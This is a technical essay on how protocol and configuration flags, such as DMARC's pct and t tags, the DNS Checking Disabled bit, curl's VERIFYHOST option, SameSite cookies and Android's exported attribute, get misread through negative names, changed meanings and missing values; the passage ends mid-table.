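Companies that sell DMARC services have described the flag in different ways. Proofpoint gives the one-level rule, as does PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489*. dmarcian describes a choice between all (100%) and nothing (0%), which fits the old meaning of `pct=0`. Receivers that follow the RFC will quarantine messages that fail under `p=reject; t=y`, but a domain owner could easily take "nothing" to mean that the record has no effect on delivery.

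The RFC's wording makes this mistake easier. Its definition of `t=y` begins with a request to "not apply the policy", and the instruction to apply a policy one level lower comes only later. The example in the appendix uses `p=quarantine`, for which one level lower is no policy, so the example fits both interpretations.

RFC 9989 also introduces a contradiction. In one passage, receivers SHOULD NOT reject a message solely because the domain publishes `p=reject`. In another passage and in the conformance section, they MUST NOT, which allows no exceptions.

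The stricter passage adds that a receiver with no other evidence about a failing message MUST treat `p=reject` as `p=quarantine`. For such a receiver, `t=y` has no effect on delivery under `p=reject`, because the receiver quarantines the message either way. The rule is again meant to protect mailing list subscribers. If a receiver rejects mail from a list, the list software may treat the subscriber's address as no longer working and remove it. The specification notes that few receivers take any such precautions, and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that".

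### Gmail's objection

In *Some Gmail comments on DMARCbis version 28*, a September message to the working group about a late draft, Chuang (2023) agreed that a test mode was useful and that the new flag covered the most useful case. But receivers had already implemented `pct`, so a second mechanism for the same purpose seemed redundant. Receivers would probably have to support both for a while, and senders gradually raising their percentage would be confused when they had to switch. Gmail did not consider this a reason to block the draft.

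Chuang also objected to the advice that domains whose users post to mailing lists SHOULD NOT publish `p=reject`. Many companies already published it, and Chuang expected them to ignore the advice. In response to this objection, Kitterman (2023) argued that mailing lists had no reasonable technical solution yet and that the group should not delay the standard for years waiting for one.

The working group kept its decision on `pct`. The published appendix answers part of the objection by explaining why percentages did not work and why the name no longer fitted. It doesn't address the extra work of supporting two tags or explain how to treat records that still contain the old one.

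### What happens to an old record

Suppose a domain published `p=reject; pct=10` in 2024 and never changed it. RFC 9989 does not list `pct` as a valid tag and requires receivers to ignore unknown tags. The official registry still lists `pct`, but as "historic", meaning that no current implementation is expected to use it. A receiver that follows the new RFC therefore ignores `pct=10`, finds no `t` tag, assumes `t=n`, and applies the full policy.

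If 200 messages fail authentication, an old receiver that applies the percentage accurately rejects about 20 and quarantines about 180. A new receiver treats the record as a request to reject all 200, although it may be more lenient based on other evidence. Under `p=quarantine; pct=10`, the old receiver quarantines about 20 messages and the new one quarantines 200.

New records have a similar problem at old receivers, which do not know `t` and fall back on the default of `pct=100`:

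| Published record | Requested from a receiver that knows only `pct` | Requested from a receiver that knows only `t` |
|---|---|---|
| `p=reject; pct=10` | reject 10%, quarantine 90% | reject all |
| `p=reject; pct=0` | quarantine all | reject all |
| `p=reject; t=y` | reject all | quarantine all |
| `p=reject; pct=50; t=y` | reject 50%, quarantine 50% | quarantine all |
| `p=reject; pct=0; t=y` | quarantine all | quarantine all |

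When a receiver doesn't recognize the only testing tag in a record, it applies the stricter policy. This is safer against forged mail, but it harms legitimate mail that fails authentication, which the owner was trying to protect. The second row is the most serious case because `pct=0` was the only partial setting that worked reliably, and it now has the opposite effect.

PowerDMARC recommends publishing both tags during the transition, but its example, the record in the fourth row, still produces different results at old and new receivers. Only the record in the last row has the same meaning for both.

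A new version number could have prevented the confusion. Every DMARC record begins with `v=DMARC1`, and RFC 9989 requires a new version when an existing tag changes, but not when a tag is added. The version is still DMARC1, so removing a tag evidently did not count as a change. A receiver therefore cannot tell from the version whether the owner wrote the record under the old rules or the new ones.

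This probably affects few domains. In the 2021 data, 482 of tens of thousands of records had a value other than 100, a few percent at most. But the owners of those domains had asked for a gradual introduction, so they are the most likely to be harmed by a sudden one.

### Changing the text or replacing the field

Both repairs wrote existing practice into the standard. With TCP, this was possible because every known implementation used the same definition. When the IETF changed the text, any software that had followed RFC 1122 now violated the standard, but no other program had to change.

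DMARC receivers agreed only on how to handle `pct=0` and `pct=100`, so the IETF had no common practice for `pct=10` to adopt. It kept the two values that worked but gave them a new name. The new name is clearer to someone writing their first record, but records written for one version of the specification don't work as intended at receivers that implement the other.

The working group could have kept `pct` and had receivers treat every value between 0 and 100 as either 0 or 100, as a participant on its mailing list suggested. This would have preserved the meaning of `pct=0` and met Gmail's objection about the burden of a second mechanism. A tag called "percentage" with only two working values would have been confusing, but arguably less harmful than a setting that silently stops working. The group could also have introduced `t` and told receivers to treat an old `pct=0` as `t=y`.

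The new flag is more likely to be implemented than the TCP correction was. A machine that adopted RFC 1122 alone would have misinterpreted messages from its neighbors, but a mail receiver can adopt `t` without waiting for other receivers. PowerDMARC notes that not all receivers have adopted it yet. Further corrections will also have to spread from receiver to receiver. Three weeks after the new RFC was published, Mihalop (2026) reported that its test for non-existent domains overlooks a newer kind of reply from the Domain Name System, so a receiver might fail to apply the policy an owner has set for such domains.

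If receivers support both `pct` and `t` for a while, as Chuang expected, they will encounter records that contain both tags, and RFC 9989 has no rule for combining them. One such record is `p=reject; pct=0; t=y`, which works best at receivers that know only one of the tags. A receiver that knows both could treat them as the same request made twice and quarantine the failing messages. It could also apply them in sequence, lowering `reject` to `quarantine` because of `t=y` and then `quarantine` to `none` because of `pct=0`, and deliver the messages as usual.

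## Do negatively named flags cause mistakes?

Style guides for programmers advise against names like `disable_check`, where true means that a protection is off. The Domain Name System (DNS) has had such a flag, Checking Disabled (CD), since 1997. Developers have argued for more than a decade about when a program should set it, but the argument has little to do with the name. Experiments on how people read negation are a better reason to avoid negative names, although none of those described below tested a security setting.

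### What the CD bit does

To look up a website's address, a laptop sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that an employer or Internet provider usually runs. The resolver gets the answer from authoritative servers, which hold the domain's records. DNSSEC adds signatures to these records. A resolver can validate a signed answer by following a chain of keys back to a trust anchor, a public key that its operator has configured it to trust.

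The CD bit in a query tells the resolver who will do the validation. The current definition comes from Arends (2005), in *DNSSEC Protocol Modifications* (RFC 4035):

- With CD=0, the client relies on the resolver. If the records fail validation, the client gets an error in their place.
- With CD=1, the client takes responsibility for validation. The resolver does not need to check the records, and it SHOULD return them even if its own policy would reject them.

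A client may have good reason to request records that the resolver would reject. The resolver's clock may be wrong, for example, or the client may have a trust anchor that the resolver lacks.

The safe setting for the CD bit therefore depends on who sends the query. A client that cannot validate needs CD=0, because with CD=1 it would accept records that nobody had checked. A client that validates can detect forged records with either setting. Arends advises simple clients that validate to set the bit, and those that don't to leave it clear unless an application asks for it. The name "Checking Disabled" describes only what the resolver does and omits the client's responsibility to check the records itself.

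### Why 1 turns checking off

RFC 2065 originally defined the CD ("Checking Disabled") bit, and Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *The AD and CD Header Bits* reproduces the definition. The designers used a spare bit in the DNS message header that older programs always set to zero. A query from an older program therefore carries CD=0, and a server that supports DNSSEC will not answer it with data that has yet to be checked. If the bit had meant "Checking Enabled", every older program would have requested unchecked data by default.

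So the designers needed a value of 1 to turn the protection off, but they could have avoided a negative name by calling the bit "Raw Data" and keeping the same values.

### The advice changed twice

| Specification | Who should set CD | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 2065 (1997) | any resolver willing to do cryptography SHOULD, on all queries | answers arrive sooner if the server doesn't have to finish checking |
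| RFC 4035 (2005) | a resolver MAY; a simple client that validates SHOULD | the server's policy might hold back data that the client would accept |
| RFC 6840 (2013) | a validating resolver SHOULD, on every query it sends upstream | results are more predictable if one resolver always does the validation |

"Upstream" means toward the authoritative servers. *Clarifications and Implementation Notes for DNS Security (DNSSEC)* (Weiler and Blacka, 2013) gives the rule in the last row, which applies even when the original client sent CD=0. A resolver can therefore receive a request for checked data and pass it on as a request for unchecked data, because it will do the checking itself.

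The meaning of CD=1 also changed. Under RFC 2065, a server could return data it had not yet checked, but never data it had found to be bad. Since RFC 4035, it SHOULD return bad data too.

RFC 4035 was also ambiguous about cached answers. A resolver might send a query with CD=0, get a server failure, and cache it, which is allowed for up to five minutes. The failure may mean that another resolver rejected the records. If a client then asks for the same name with CD=1, the cached failure is the wrong answer, because this client wants to see the records anyway. Weiler and Blacka require the resolver to send a new query in this case and note that the problem never arises for resolvers that always set CD.

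In February 2017, Petr Špaček reported that the official registry of DNS header flags did not refer to the 2013 rule, so implementers would probably overlook the new behavior. A reviewer verified the report three weeks later, according to the RFC Editor.

### One query under three models

Suppose a laptop that cannot validate sends a CD=0 query to an office resolver. The office resolver passes its queries to the Internet provider's resolver, which contacts the authoritative servers. Both resolvers can validate, neither has the answer in its cache, and the provider has a trust anchor that covers the name. An appendix to RFC 6840 describes three models that the office resolver could follow:

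| Model | If the office has a trust anchor for the name | If the office has none |
|---|---|---|
| always set | sends CD=1; only the office validates | sends CD=1; nobody has to validate |
| never set when receiving CD=0 | sends CD=0; the provider validates, then the office | sends CD=0; only the provider validates |
| sometimes set | sends CD=1; only the office validates | sends CD=0; only the provider validates |

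RFC 6840 recommends "always set" and marks the other two models NOT RECOMMENDED. Always setting the bit makes validation more predictable and lets the office's cache hold all existing data, including data the provider would have rejected, in case a client later asks for it. This model is also the simplest to program. The appendix describes it in five cases, compared with seven for "never set" and nine for "sometimes set".

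The drawback appears in the top right cell, where the laptop requested checked data but no resolver had to check it. Weiler and Blacka acknowledge in the RFC's security section that a resolver that sets CD gives up the benefit of stricter rules or a more complete set of trust anchors upstream. The missing trust anchors mattered more when many domains had separate ones. The DNS root has been signed since 2010, and a resolver with the root key has a trust anchor for every name, so the cases in the right-hand column should now be rare. A resolver that sets CD still loses the benefit of stricter upstream rules.

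### The BIND developer's objection

BIND is a widely used DNS server program from the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC). During the working group's final review in January 2012, one of BIND's developers objected to the new rule, calling it bad advice even for two resolvers with the same trust anchors (Andrews, 2012, *WGLC*).

Suppose the domain has three authoritative servers, and one still has old records whose signatures are no longer valid. The office resolver sends a query with CD=1 to the provider's resolver, which happens to query the server with the old records and returns them unchecked. The office resolver detects that they are invalid, but it cannot control which authoritative server the provider's resolver queries next, so the laptop may get an error even though the other two servers have valid records. With CD=0, the provider's resolver would have detected the problem and tried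 another server.

Andrews therefore wanted resolvers to send CD=0 first and, if that returned a server failure, to retry with CD=1 in case the upstream resolver had a wrong clock or a bad trust anchor. The same reasoning applies to forged answers. Andrews (2020) argues in *which breakage is this?* that a resolver in the middle of the chain has to validate so that it can ignore a forgery and wait for the genuine answer.

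The IETF published the rule anyway. In *Cutting a zone with DNSSEC*, Andrews (2015) called RFC 6840 "just plain wrong" and added that BIND did not follow it.

BIND's code was less consistent than that. Two years later, ISC's ticket *CD set incorrectly* (2017) reported that BIND always set CD=1 on queries to forwarders, meaning upstream resolvers such as the provider's in the example. The developers had intended BIND to send CD=0 first and then CD=1 after a failure, as a comment in the code described. The two statements can both be true, because RFC 6840's rule also covers queries sent directly to authoritative servers. But Andrews's objection was about chains of resolvers, where BIND was doing what he, a BIND developer, had called wrong.

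The behavior was still causing complaints in April 2022. A user whose internal BIND servers forwarded all queries to a second set of servers reported that some domains stopped resolving at random and one failed consistently. Andrews (2022) replied in *DNSSEC and forwarding* that the consistent failure was due partly to that domain's faulty records and partly to BIND, which did not retry with CD=0 when validation failed. Andrews wrote that the simplest fix was to send CD=1 only when the client requests it, and included a patch to do this.

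That fix can stop negative trust anchors from working. These are local exceptions that operators set to make a resolver skip validation for one domain, for instance because its owner has broken the signatures by mistake. According to ISC's *NTAs do not work with "forward only;" to a validating resolver*, if a resolver with such an exception sends CD=0 to a forwarder that validates, the forwarder rejects the records and returns a failure, so the exception has no effect. In 2022, BIND had code that set CD for forwarded queries under an exception, and the patch would have deleted it.

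Another proposal, ISC's *Implement toggling CD flag when using a forwarder*, is for the resolver to retry a failed query with the opposite CD value, whichever it used first. Retrying with CD=1 gets around a forwarder with a wrong clock or old trust anchors, while retrying with CD=0 makes the forwarder discard bad data and look for better data. This seems to be the most robust option, since each value fails in cases where the other works, and it adds a query only after a failure.

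Unbound, a competing resolver, adopted nearly the same policy. Its developer Wijngaards (2016) changed it to send CD=0 to forwarders (*message is bogus, non secure rrset with Unbound as local caching resolver*), but only on the first attempt if it has a trust anchor for the name. Queries to authoritative servers still carry CD=1.

Homburg (2020), in *which breakage is this?*, objected to implementers departing from the standard, arguing that resolvers should send CD=1 for interoperability unless another standard requires them to clear the bit. The discussion was about DNS64, which constructs IPv6 addresses for sites that have only older IPv4 ones. A client can turn DNS64 off by setting CD together with another bit, so CD now affects more than validation.

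### Unchecked data in the cache

Records that a resolver fetches for a CD=1 query can also affect clients that send CD=0. In *Handling Unvalidated Data during DNSSEC Troubleshooting*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) find the specifications ambiguous about what a resolver should do with such records. If the resolver reuses them for a CD=0 query, validation may fail even though valid records are available, and may keep failing until the stored copies expire. An attacker could cause this to make a domain unreachable.

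The draft recommends keeping unvalidated records for only 3 to 30 seconds in most cases, and never for more than five minutes. For CD=0 queries, resolvers would have to use validated versions of all the records in the chain of keys. The draft was an individual submission that no working group had adopted when it expired in October 2025.

BIND has since fixed a fault of this type. It stores the results of CD=1 queries as "pending" and validates them when a CD=0 query arrives. According to ISC's *Release Notes*, BIND skipped this later validation for two kinds of record in the chain of keys if they had no stored signatures, so validation failed unnecessarily. Version 9.20.7 validates these records. BIND also queries again if the stored data is invalid, in case the domain's owner has corrected the problem.

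The draft treats CD=1 mainly as a troubleshooting tool, but under RFC 6840 it is the normal setting for every validating resolver. Zhang and colleagues recognize the conflict. If resolvers cached the results of CD=1 queries only briefly, they would have to fetch many ordinary records more often. Zhang and colleagues expect the extra traffic to be limited, because the resolver that sent CD=1 can keep the records for their full lifetime once it has validated them.

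### Did the name cause the dispute?

Negative names probably don't cause mistakes. In the discussions above, nobody mistakes 1 for the value that turns checking on. Andrews and the editors of RFC 6840 agree on what the bit does at the upstream resolver but disagree about which resolver should validate. If the IETF renamed the bit "Checking Enabled" and swapped the values, the three models would remain, and Andrews would object to "always clear" for the same reasons.

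Programs also differ in how they set the CD bit in replies, but a contradiction in the specification is a more likely cause than the flag's name. RFC 4035 requires every server that supports DNSSEC to copy the bit from the query to the response, but later recommends that authoritative servers clear it. An authoritative server that receives CD=1 cannot do both. An engineer at the DNS company Dyn asked the Knot server's developers why it had begun clearing the bit, which seemed to contradict the copying rule (Gignac, 2016). In *Fortinet contact?*, a mailing list thread about a public resolver that had trouble with some domains, one participant suspected that the resolver expected authoritative servers to copy the bit. Another found the RFC confusing and thought that their PowerDNS server was right to clear it.

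The name may have done more harm inside BIND. One of its internal options, `NOCDFLAG`, stops BIND from setting the flag that disables checking. Another, `NONTA`, makes it ignore negative trust anchors, which are themselves exceptions to validation. The code tests whether `NONTA` is off to decide whether the exceptions apply. A programmer could easily reverse a condition like this. The 2017 ticket is only weak evidence that negative names cause such mistakes, because it describes a mismatch between the code and its comment without giving a cause, and the mismatch concerned which value to try first.

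### Experiments on negation

In a 1972 psychology experiment, Herbert Clark and William Chase timed people as they judged whether a sentence such as "The star isn't above the plus" correctly described a picture beside it. People took about two seconds on average to judge affirmative sentences and well over half a second longer to judge negative ones. They were slowest when the negative sentence was true.

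The difficulty of understanding a negative sentence depends on context. In 1965, Peter Wason showed people eight numbered circles, seven of one color and one of another, and had them complete sentences about individual circles. They completed a negative sentence faster when it was about the odd one out than when it was about one of the seven. Negation is apparently easier when it denies something the reader had reason to expect.

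This should help a name like "Checking Disabled", because readers expect checking to be on and the name marks an exception. `disable_check: true` is then fairly easy to understand. `disable_check: false` is harder because it negates the exception, which is already a negation.

*Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, a 2017 paper by Shulamyt Ajami, Yonatan Woodbridge and Dror Feitelson, describes an experiment in which 220 professional programmers interpreted short pieces of code in an online game. The snippets had similar functions but different structures, and the researchers measured the programmers' speed and accuracy. Some negated conditions were harder to understand than their positive equivalents, but others were not.

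These results make it plausible that negative flag names cause some mistakes, but they can't show how many. The participants read either sentences about symbols or short pieces of code. None had to implement a specification, choose a value for a security setting, or decide what a missing flag meant. A direct test would give two groups of programmers the same specification, with a flag called `disable_check` in one version and `require_check` in the other, and count how often each group's programs left out the check. It would need to vary the default separately, because changing a flag's name usually changes the default as well.

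### A printer setting with two negatives

The Windows setting `NoWarningNoElevationOnInstall` controls whether users see a warning and a request for administrator rights when the Point and Print feature installs a printer's driver from a print server. In its July 2021 advisory on PrintNightmare, a serious flaw in the Windows printing service, Microsoft told administrators to make sure this setting was either 0 or not defined, and warned that a value of 1 leaves a system vulnerable by design.

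An administrator has to work out that 0 means "not no warning" and "not no elevation". Logically, the opposite of "no warning and no elevation" is "a warning or elevation, or both", but in Windows a value of 0 produces both. Even a careful reader therefore needs the documentation as well as the name.

The advisory gave the same instruction for a second setting, `UpdatePromptSettings`, which covers updates to drivers. This name contains no negative, but it is hardly clearer, since 0 could easily suggest that there are no prompts. Updates in July and August 2021 then brought in a third setting with the opposite polarity and changed its default:

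| Setting | Protective value | Meaning if absent |
|---|---|---|
| `NoWarningNoElevationOnInstall` | 0 | 0 |
| `UpdatePromptSettings` | 0 | 0 |
| `RestrictDriverInstallationToAdministrators` | 1 | 0 at first, then 1 from August 10, 2021 |

When the third setting is 1, only administrators can install printer drivers, whatever the other two settings are. An administrator who remembers "0 is safe" and sets all three to 0 would turn this restriction off. Microsoft's guidance shows that the company thought the values needed explaining, but it doesn't report how many administrators got them wrong. The Model Context Protocol for AI agents also has a group of flags whose safe values differ.

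### Why negative names persist

In its design guidelines for the .NET programming platform, Microsoft advises developers to give true-or-false properties affirmative names, such as `CanSeek` instead of `CantSeek`.

Developers have a practical reason to ignore this advice. In many programming languages and data formats, a true-or-false value is false by default. In Go, for example, new variables of this type start as false. In HTML, a true-or-false attribute is false unless it is present. Buttons normally work, so HTML has an attribute called `disabled`. If it had `enabled` instead, authors would have to add it to every working button. The designers of the CD bit were in the same position, because older programs already sent zero.

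A flag can default to false without having a negative name. The World Wide Web Consortium's design principles for web features recommend names that make the default behavior obvious without using a negative. Their example is `once`, an option that is false by default and, when true, makes a program respond to an event, such as a mouse click, only the first time it happens. Calling it `repeat` would have required a default of true, and `noRepeat` would have been a negative name.

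Security settings can name the dangerous behavior directly. In Go's standard library, the setting that turns off certificate checks is `InsecureSkipVerify`. It defaults to false, so a program checks certificates unless its author writes code containing the word "insecure".

Positive names can also cause faults if a programmer introduces them in only one place. In the invented file-sharing service, Program B's programmer replaced `disable_check` with a positively named variable but kept the default of false, so the program skipped the scan when the flag was missing.

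## What does a missing or mistyped value mean?

In 2012, an iPhone app for managing Rackspace cloud servers had almost exactly the same fault as Program B. The app connected to the servers through a library that checked certificates by default. A framework between the app and the library had a switch, `validateSSLSwitch`, that let users choose whether to check certificates. The app never displayed the switch, so the switch kept the value 0, the programming language's default for a new variable. The framework treated 0 as the user's choice and turned on `ignoreSSLValidation`, which disabled the library's check.

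Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues found this fault while studying how programs other than web browsers check certificates (*The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, 2012). They learned that it was an oversight and that later releases of the app would correct it. In the Rackspace case, nobody had supplied a value. Programmers at Amazon and PayPal did supply one for a similar setting, but they wrote `true` where the setting expected a number.

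### A yes-or-no name with three values

Many programs fetch data from servers with curl, a command-line tool, or with libcurl, the library behind it. When a program connects over HTTPS, libcurl makes two checks on the server's certificate, and each has its own setting:

- `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` controls whether a trusted authority must have signed the certificate. It is true or false, and the default is true.
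- `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` controls whether the name in the certificate must match the server that the program wanted. It is a number, and the default is 2.

A program needs both checks. Anyone who owns a domain can get a properly signed certificate for it, so a program that runs only the first can't distinguish a payment company's server from an impostor's.

In 2012 the second setting had three values. With 0, libcurl ignored the name, and with 2 it required a match. With 1, the certificate had to contain a name, but libcurl accepted any name. According to curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2012), the value 1 was a debugging aid that never made sense in production.

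PHP, a language that many online shops use, turned `true` into this debugging value in four steps:

1. A programmer sets `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` to `true`, intending to turn the check on.
2. The option takes an integer, so PHP converts `true` to 1, as it does everywhere else in the language.
3. Libcurl receives 1, which is a valid value, and reports no error.
4. When the program connects, libcurl confirms that the certificate has a name but not that it is the right one.

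| What the PHP code sets | What libcurl uses | Effect in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | the name must match |
| `2` | 2 | the name must match |
| `true` | 1 | any name passes |
| `false` | 0 | any name passes |

A programmer who didn't know about the setting was therefore safer than one who tried to turn it on. In *Curl silently accepts boolean true for SSL_VERIFYHOST*, a report to PHP's bug tracker, ircmaxell (2012) warned that such faults are very hard to find by reading code because the line looks correct. Testing against the real server doesn't reveal them either, since a genuine certificate passes with any of the three values.

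### What the study tested

Georgiev and colleagues ran programs on Windows, Linux, Android and iOS and diverted their connections to a server that posed as the real one. The server presented three kinds of certificate: a self-signed one with the right name, a self-signed one with a wrong name, and a valid one that a trusted authority had issued for an unrelated domain. A program that checked certificates properly would refuse all three. When a program accepted any of them, the team looked for the cause in its source code, or reverse-engineered the program if the source was not available.

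Many programs failed, including a mobile app from the bank Chase, several instant messengers, and the software that online shops used to send customers' card details to payment companies. The team traced three of the failures to `true` in the name setting:

- Amazon's PHP library for its payment service set both options to `true`. A companion tool, which shops used to confirm that a payment notice really came from Amazon, had much the same fault.
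- PayPal's Payments Standard library originally set both options to `false`. A release in April 2012 changed both to `true`, which repaired the signature check but not the name check.
- PayPal's Invoicing library had one function for both options, with a parameter called `$trustAllConnection`. The function stored the opposite of the parameter, so a programmer who passed `false`, to trust nobody without checks, also ended up with 1.

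Other failures had nothing to do with confusing values. Most payment modules for four popular shopping carts turned the checks off, and the Chase app replaced the standard check with code that did nothing. Engineers at two large payment companies did make the `true` mistake, one of them while trying to close a security hole. The study describes its sample as representative but gives no failure rate, so it can't show how often programmers made that mistake.

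### Was curl to blame?

Georgiev and colleagues called curl's interface "almost perversely bad" because two settings with similar names took different types of values. Stenberg found the paper on October 24, 2012, and replied the next day in a blog post, *libcurl claimed to be dangerous*. He wrote that the interface had worked this way for more than ten years without objection, and that libcurl has no true-or-false settings because every such option is technically an integer. He also complained that the researchers had not sent a bug report or a patch before publishing.

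Horowitz (2012) defended curl on its mailing list, writing that "cURL defaults are secure". On this view, no program needed to change the setting, and anyone who did should have read the documentation first.

Both points are true, but neither explains why the mistake was so easy to make. The PHP manual had listed the values 0, 1 and 2 since at least April 2002, but the programmers at Amazon and PayPal still wrote `true`. The lack of complaints is weak evidence because a program with the fault worked normally unless somebody attacked it. One PHP developer suggested that the name was the problem, since `VERIFYHOST` sounds like a yes-or-no setting for whether to verify the host, when the option selects which method of verification to use.

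Georgiev and colleagues concluded that safe defaults may not be enough. They also advised application developers never to rely on defaults, since these differ between versions (curl itself checked no certificates by default before version 7.10). This advice is in tension with their own evidence, because Amazon's programmers set the option explicitly and would have been safe if they had left it alone.

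### Who should repair it?

On October 24, 2012, a programmer who signed as JJ proposed that PHP should send libcurl a 2 whenever a program set this option to `true`. Several PHP developers objected that `true` becomes 1 everywhere else in PHP and that somebody might have chosen 1 on purpose. PHP's curl functions were also meant to be a thin layer over libcurl, so that programmers could rely on libcurl's documentation. The group settled on a notice that warned the programmer but still let `true` become 1, and merged it the following day.

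Curl's developers had a similar choice. Horowitz had suggested making 1 behave like 2, with an obscure new number for anyone who needed the old behavior. Stenberg worried that programmers would learn that 1 was safe, and that their code would then run without the name check on any machine with an older libcurl. If 1 returned an error, they would have to write 2, which is safe in every version. Stenberg therefore made libcurl 7.28.1, released on November 20, 2012, return an error for 1 and leave the setting unchanged. A program that ignored the error normally kept the default of 2.

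The ban broke some PHP scripts in a way unrelated to certificates. PHP has a function that applies a list of curl options in order and stops at the first one that fails. In a December report, *CURL >= 7.28.1 no longer support value 1 for CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST*, blueness (2012) described a script that lost the beginning of each web page. Libcurl had rejected the 1, so PHP skipped the remaining options, including one that would have returned the response headers with the page. The script was written to remove those headers, so it removed the start of the page instead. The test page used plain HTTP, so there was no certificate to check. When a user reported the same problem to curl's developers in *curl-7.28.1* (2012), they closed the report because the fault lay in PHP's layer.

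PHP's developers then adopted much of what they had refused in October. Under a plan from Charron (2012), who maintained the curl functions, PHP changed both `true` and 1 to 2 with libcurl 7.28.1 or later, and displayed a notice. With an older libcurl, PHP still passed 1 to the library, so the same line of PHP checked the name on one machine and not on another.

Libcurl no longer returns the error. According to curl's current documentation, the value has had three meanings:

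| Version of libcurl | What 1 does |
|---|---|
| 7.28.0 and earlier | accepts any name (as a debugging option) |
| 7.28.1 to 7.65.3 | returns an error and leaves the setting unchanged |
| 7.66.0 and later | requires the name to match, like 2 |

The last row shows the behavior Horowitz had proposed. The documentation gives no reason for the change, but Stenberg's objection becomes weaker as copies of libcurl from before the ban fall out of use.

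### When an empty field turns off the check

Java's standard security library handled a missing value less safely than a misspelled one. In the version that Georgiev and colleagues examined, a field identified the protocol. If the field contained `HTTPS` or `LDAP`, the library checked the server's name by that protocol's rules. If it contained any other non-empty value, the library stopped with an error. But if it was empty or null, the library skipped the name check and reported nothing. Georgiev and colleagues guess that this was meant to help programmers who used other protocols and would write their own check.

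Programmers who used the library's lower-level interface got an empty field automatically. The interface's documentation didn't explain this, although a warning appeared deep in a separate reference guide. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a widely used library for web requests, used this interface and had no name check of its own. Version 4 added a check, but years later other packages still shipped with version 3, and every application built on them had the same fault.

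### A new meaning for a missing cookie attribute

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser. The browser sends it back with later requests to that site, which is how many sites recognize a logged-in user. These requests can also start from a page on a different site. In an attack called cross-site request forgery, a malicious page uses this to make a visitor's browser send an instruction that appears to come from the visitor, for example to a bank.

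The `SameSite` attribute limits when the browser sends a cookie:

- `Strict`: only with requests that start from the same site;
- `Lax`: also when the user follows an ordinary link from another site;
- `None`: with requests from any site.

At first `SameSite` had only two values, `Strict` and `Lax`. A cookie without the attribute had no restriction, so a site was unprotected unless it set one of them. In 2019 Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, proposed treating a missing attribute as `Lax`. A site that needed the old behavior would have to set the new value `None` together with `Secure`, an attribute that limits the cookie to encrypted connections.

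About 45% of page visits involved a cookie that the new default could block. Chromium's developers still expected little visible damage. In one data set, 25 sites accounted for about half of all cookies sent to other sites, and most users who already blocked such cookies had never needed to make an exception.

Microsoft found a serious problem in its own login services. A website that used them would set a cookie without `SameSite` and send the user to Microsoft's login page. After the login, the browser returned to the website with a POST request, the kind that submits a form. Browsers that treated the missing value as `Lax` didn't send the cookie with a POST from another site, so the website treated the login as failed and restarted it in a loop. The cookie was meant to prevent request forgery, so the new protection had disabled an older one.

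Chromium's developers responded with a temporary exception. For two minutes after a site set a cookie without the attribute, Chrome would send the cookie with such POST requests. One reply pointed out that two minutes might not be enough for someone who has to fetch a security key from another computer. While the exception lasted, Chrome treated a missing attribute slightly differently from an explicit `Lax`.

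### Browsers that misread None

Sites that followed the new advice ran into trouble with two groups of older browsers, listed in Chromium's *SameSite=None* (2019). Chrome 51 to 66 and old versions of UC Browser rejected any cookie marked `None`. This correctly followed the specification at the time, which told browsers to ignore a cookie with an unknown `SameSite` value. Safari on macOS 10.14 and every browser on iOS 12 treated `None` as `Strict`, its exact opposite. Merewood (2019) reported this bug to Safari's developers in May 2019, in *Cookies with SameSite=None or SameSite=invalid treated as Strict*.

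The same cookie could therefore have three different effects:

| `SameSite` value | Chrome 51 to 66 | Safari on macOS 10.14 | Specification approved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | no restriction | no restriction | treated like `Lax` |
| `None` | cookie rejected | treated as `Strict` | no restriction, but requires `Secure` |
| unrecognized | cookie rejected | treated as `Strict` | treated like `Lax` |

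The last column comes from *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), which the IESG approved as a proposed standard in December 2025. A misspelled value now has the same effect as a missing one. But in Chromium's 2019 discussion, participants quoted one rule that treated an unrecognized value as `None` and another that treated a missing one as `Lax`. Together, these rules would have given a site that misspelled `Strict` less protection than one that omitted the value.

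Apple's repair had a similar side effect. Bates (2019) records in *Changeset 252153* that Apple's software stopped treating empty and invalid values as `Strict`. The software now applied `None` when sites used it, but a site that mistyped `Strict` presumably lost the protection it had been getting by accident. The repair did not reach macOS 10.14.

GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, had to choose which users to inconvenience. It added `None` to its cookies because of Chrome's new default, and users of some older browsers then had to log in again whenever they followed a GitLab link from Gmail or Slack (GitLab's *SameSite=None is not compatible with older browsers*). Google's developer site web.dev suggests setting every such cookie twice, once with the new attributes and once without, so that each browser can use the copy it handles correctly. A site can also identify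 the browser and leave out `None` for those known to mishandle it. Either way, the site has to keep supporting the old meaning. One participant in Chromium's discussion had suggested avoiding the problem by creating a new attribute, such as `CrossSite=allowed`, instead of adding a new value to the old one.

### A default that depended on another field

An Android app consists of components, such as screens and background services. Any app can start a component whose `android:exported` setting is true. If the setting is false, only the app itself, apps that share its user ID, and privileged parts of the system can start the component.

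For years, the default value of `exported` depended on whether the component had an intent filter, which declares the kinds of request the component can answer. SonarSource, which makes software that checks code for faults, warns that in apps written for versions before Android 12, an intent filter makes `exported` true by default. A programmer who added a filter for use inside the app could therefore open the component to every other app on the phone without setting `exported` at all. Content providers, which share an app's data, had a different default, which was true up to Android 4.1.1. Android Developers' *android:exported* warns that a missing value could therefore mean different things on different devices, and advises programmers to always state it.

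Android 12 turned part of this advice into a requirement. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, an app that targets Android 12 or later must state `exported` for every activity, service or broadcast receiver that has an intent filter. (An activity is a screen, and a broadcast receiver responds to announcements from the system or other apps.) If the value is missing, the app won't build with current programming tools. With older tools it builds but can't be installed on the phone. The same release handled missing values for cookies inside apps differently, by changing the default to match Chrome's.

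Requiring a value doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks about it. Android's developers updated their own apps with an automated tool, which wrote in whatever the default had been (Android's *Add an exported flag in manifest*). This kept the apps working, but any component that was open by accident stayed open, and the mistake became harder to spot because an explicit `true` looks deliberate.

### What each repair breaks

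| Repair | Example | What stops working | What stays unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
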